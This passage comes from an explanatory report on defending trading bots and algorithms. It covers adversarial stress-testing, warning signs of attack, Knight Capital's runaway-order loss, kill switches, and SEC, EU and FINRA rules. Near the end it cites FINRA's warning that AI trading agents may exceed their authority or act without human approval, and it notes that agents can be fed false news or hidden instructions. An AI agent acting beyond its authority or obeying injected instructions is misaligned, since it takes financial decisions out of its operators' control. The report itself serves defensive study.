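| Move profits out immediately | 0xbad, 2022 | Limited it to about 297 WETH | Extra gas and less capital for the next trade |
| Check prices against an independent source | STG trade, April 2023 | Prevented the loss | Tokens without a reliable outside price |
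| Spend at most ten times expected profit | STG trade, April 2023 | Limited it to about $7,000 | Almost none on this trade, but more for low-margin strategies |
| Limit how far quotes can move in a few minutes | Timber Hill, 2007–08 | Limited the loss | Slower reaction to real news |
| Let a separate signer pay only listed recipients | ElizaOS test, 2025 | Prevented the transfer | Delay before paying anyone new |
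| Cap bets at 100% of capital, using the broker's records | TradeTrap simulation, 2025 | Limited the loss | Trades that need borrowed money or shares |

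## Testing, monitoring and shutdown

Spending limits reduce the damage from an attack, but operators would rather find the weakness before an attacker does, or at least notice the attack and stop it. The usual tests of trading software often miss these weaknesses, and some attacks finish too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

### Why past prices make a poor test

Operators often backtest trading software by replaying past prices and orders through it. A backtest estimates what the software would have earned if nobody had reacted to it, so it doesn't account for attackers, who change their behaviour in response to the software.

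If Timber Hill had tested its robot on orders recorded in the months before the Oslo traders found the flaw, the robot would have raised its quotes after each small purchase, but nobody in the recording would have noticed and sold it a large lot at the higher price. A recording of the attack would have exposed the flaw in the old rule, but it would have been a poor test of a new rule, because the recorded traders would have kept placing orders designed for the old one.

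A private copy of a blockchain is more realistic because its contracts respond to the bot's trades. But it contains only existing contracts, and jaredfromsubway lost its money to new ones.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms on past periods of market stress, some on invented scenarios and some on both. The regulator praised firms that quickly added new crises to their test data, and found that other firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few kinds of market. Replaying a crash tests an algorithm harder than replaying a quiet week, but the traders in the recording still don't react to the algorithm's orders.

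Firms in the review also sent small pilot trades to the live market and studied the results closely. These trades involve real counterparties, but an attacker can let them succeed, as can happen with a small test purchase of a malicious token.

### An adversary that profits from the system's losses

A better test adds an opponent, a learning program that is rewarded for the trading system's losses. The tester gives the program certain powers, such as placing orders of any size, and runs it against the system many times. The program keeps the tactics that cost the system most. It could learn, for example, that four small purchases make a large one profitable against the robot in the earlier worked example.

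Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a simulated market maker. At each of 200 steps, the market maker offered to buy one unit and sell one unit. Trades on each side arrived at this average rate:

Rate = A × e^(−kδ)

Here δ is the distance between the market maker's quote and the current price, A is how often orders arrive, and k is how sharply trading falls as the quote moves away from the price. The adversary controlled A, k and the drift (the price's average movement up or down), and could also see the market maker's inventory.

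When the adversary controlled only the drift, it learned to push the price down as fast as the rules allowed if the market maker held stock, and up if the market maker had sold more than it owned. A market maker that held 10 units for a whole run would have lost 50 to the drift, out of typical earnings of about 67. The market maker learned to keep its inventory small.

Spooner and Savani then tested the trained market makers in an ordinary market with no adversary.

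| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation | Profit divided by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market conditions | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random market conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls A, k and drift | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Fixed conditions, with a penalty for holding inventory | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 |

Adversarial training reduced the market maker's average profit by about 3% and made its results 44% less variable. The last row shows that a simple penalty for holding inventory achieved almost the same stability but reduced profit slightly more.

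The results depended heavily on what the adversary controlled. When it controlled only A or only k, it made trades rarer, and the market maker learned nothing useful. The test also could not have revealed Timber Hill's flaw, because every order was for one unit and trades did not move the price.

An operator therefore has to give the test adversary powers that match the way the system could lose money. An adversary testing a bot like jaredfromsubway would need to write its own tokens and change their behaviour after the bot's simulation. Its reward would have to count open allowances as well as money already taken.

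### Newer adversarial tests

Later researchers gave the adversary other powers. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes a 2021 design by Gašperov and Kostanjčar in which the adversary shifts the market maker's quotes directly. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) added a competing market maker rewarded for reducing the first one's performance, while a separate adversary set the order flow and volatility. The competing market maker is closer to a real attacker because it trades in the same market.

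*ARL-Based Multi-Action Market Making with Hawkes Processes and Variable Volatility* (2025) trained the adversary for at least 50,000 simulated runs, then used the finished adversary to train and test market makers. *Robust Market Making* also let the market maker refuse to quote, as a real firm can when conditions look dangerous. A test against a finished adversary shows only that the market maker can withstand that opponent. Spooner and Savani therefore trained a new adversary against the finished market maker, and it did not find a better attack.

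Even that check can make a system look safer than it is. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, repeated the 2020 method in a market where orders arrived in clusters and trades moved the price. They compared it with training under random conditions and with their own version, which added a neural network for recognising sequences and let the adversary control the clustering and price impact. They then tested each market maker in 19 markets. The table shows the average result in the worst 10% of runs for four of these markets.

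| Test market | Fixed training | Random training | 2020 method | Yang and Xu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Clustered orders | 7.4 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
| Falling price | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Rising price, few orders, clustering and price impact | −4.9 | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

The 2020 method beat random training in only nine of the 19 markets, even though neither it nor its adversary seemed able to improve against the other. Yang and Xu's version beat the 2020 method in all 19 and random training in 18.

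They attribute the 2020 method's failures mainly to its difficulty recognising clustered orders and other patterns that develop over time. Their full results suggest another cause, the direction of prices. The 2020 method did better than random training in all six markets where the price tended to rise and worse in all five where it tended to fall. The randomly trained market makers usually ended with a short position of about 1.5 units, compared with about 0.5 for the 2020 method, so they benefited more from falling prices.

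The market makers may also have needed more training. In the standard market, which both papers set up the same way, Yang and Xu's best market maker earned 27.0 on average, compared with 65.1 for Spooner and Savani's. The newer results are therefore better evidence of which method learns quickly than of which finished system is safest. None of these studies tested a live trading system against a human attacker.

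### Warning signs

An operator can also look for attacks in the system's own records. A run of small profits from one new counterparty may be bait, as it was for jaredfromsubway. But bots constantly make small profits from unfamiliar tokens, so an alarm for this alone would go off all the time. A more useful alarm would compare the profit with the amount at risk. Jaredfromsubway's approvals to the fake wrappers grew more than 12,000-fold, and one of the trades made as they grew earned about $2.

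For a market maker, the equivalent check is the profit on each round trip. Whenever its inventory returns to an earlier level, the software can calculate how much cash it has gained or lost since it was last at that level, without knowing who it traded with. A market maker should earn the spread on average, so repeated losses in one share suggest that someone can predict its quotes.

A firm that completes 10,000 round trips a day, each with an even chance of losing money, should expect about five streaks of ten or more losses every day by chance. A better-informed trader can also win repeatedly against the firm without exploiting a flaw. An alarm for the Oslo traders' pattern, a sequence of small trades in one direction followed by a large trade back, would sound less often than an alarm for losing streaks.

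Comparing simulated and actual results is useful only if the operator compares the right things. Profits often differ from the simulation because other people's trades change the price. Jaredfromsubway's profit could have matched its simulation even though the allowance left open afterwards did not match.

| Signal | Case | When it appeared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small profits from new contracts | Jaredfromsubway | Nearly a day before the loss | Very many |
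| An allowance left open after a trade | Jaredfromsubway | 19 to 54 minutes before the loss, depending on the account | Few, if the bot approves exact amounts |
| Round trips that favour the other side | Timber Hill | Months before the firm changed the rule | Many, unless the alarm looks for a specific sequence |
| Fewer tokens received than the log showed | Salmonella | After the first purchase | Some, because honest tokens can charge a transfer fee |
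| Positions that differ from the broker's records | TradeTrap simulation | As soon as the attacker altered the records | Few, apart from delays in updating |

The bots' trading results showed no comparable warning signs before the 0xbad theft or the broken bundles of April 2023. An operator would have had to find the flaw in the code before an attacker exploited it.

Someone also has to act on the alarms. The FCA found that some firms were under pressure because a few employees had to investigate a large volume of market-abuse alerts. Those alerts flag possible misconduct by the firm's own algorithms, but attack alerts would create the same problem. It makes sense to stop trading automatically on a reliable signal, such as an unexpected open allowance, and to have a person review noisier ones.

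### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was not attacked, but its loss shows what happens when a firm has warnings and no procedure for stopping trading. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

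Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones. It originally counted the shares traded so that it could stop when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counting step in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders and did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

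The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened. They contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts when trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all the loss.

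Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong guess would only have delayed the repair.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to fix its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send faulty orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case.

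### Losses that a kill switch cannot interrupt

A kill switch stops a trading system and usually cancels its unfilled orders. It works best against a loss that builds over many trades, as at Knight or Timber Hill. The operator still has to decide what to do with the remaining positions, because selling them in a hurry can add to the loss.

A kill switch can't interrupt a blockchain transaction halfway through, so it could not have stopped the sweep of jaredfromsubway's tokens once the sweep was running. The operator could have acted in the minutes before the sweep, but stopping the bot from trading would not have been enough, because the allowances were already open.

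An effective shutdown would have moved the tokens to another wallet or cancelled the allowances. Moving the tokens would have been simpler, because the bot had 60 open allowances but only three kinds of token at risk. The rescue transaction would still have had to wait to be included in a block, and an attacker who saw it could have paid to go first. Operators should therefore prepare the transaction in advance and send it privately.

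### What US and EU rules require

The main US requirement is the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets more detailed duties. The table summarises both, using the SEC's Knight order and ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

| Subject | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates | Limit prices, order values, order volumes, numbers of messages and repeated executions |
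| Testing and review | Review the controls regularly, with an annual certification by the chief executive | Test algorithms before use and after material changes, and confirm that systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months |
| Stopping | Prevent orders over the limits automatically | Monitor trading in real time and have a kill function that can cancel waiting orders |

The SEC does not name a kill switch in its list of US requirements. But in Knight's case, it said the firm needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

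ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it explains what supervisors expect. Traders should not be able to override the main limits themselves, even by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. When an algorithm splits an order, the firm should check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original, which addresses the fault that caused Knight's losses.

These rules deal mainly with faulty orders and disorderly markets. Each quote from Timber Hill's robot could have passed limits on price and size, and a test of how many messages the system could handle would not have found the flaw. A limit on repeated executions might have paused the robot, depending on how low the firm set that limit.

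The FCA found that all ten firms in its review had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some had outdated policies or had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls. It later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of progress from two firms.

### Guidance on AI agents

Neither the EU regulation nor the law behind it specifically mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their annual reviews. Compliance staff need a general understanding of how a trading algorithm works, so a firm has to be able to explain how AI affects trading decisions. Firms should also consider AI-generated trading signals when they set order limits. ESMA says retraining a model may call for a new test, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change.

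FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, applies its existing rules to AI. Its *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may exceed their authority, act without human approval or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider tracking agents' actions, restricting what they can do and deciding which steps a person must approve. The risks it lists for agents are mostly the agents' own mistakes, and do not include an outsider feeding an agent false news or hidden instructions.

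The guidance may soon matter more for trading. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert reports that brokerages are beginning to explore agents that develop strategies and execute trades. He says his observations create no new requirements.

### Operators outside the rules

The US market access rule applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to the markets. It does not require someone who runs a trading program through a broker to test the program, although the broker must check the orders. Those checks can stop an order that is far too large, but probably not an ordinary sale prompted by false news.

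The EU regulation is somewhat broader. It covers investment firms that use trading algorithms, including ones they buy, and some exchange members that don't need authorisation as investment firms. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must make sure those clients comply too. If the client is not an investment firm, the provider is solely responsible.

Operators of blockchain bots generally fall outside both sets of rules, because they trade tokens through smart contracts instead of securities through a broker or a regulated exchange. The rules could still apply if a token legally counts as a security. The anonymous operator of a bot such as jaredfromsubway normally has no broker to block the bot's orders and no regulator to ask whether the software has been tested.
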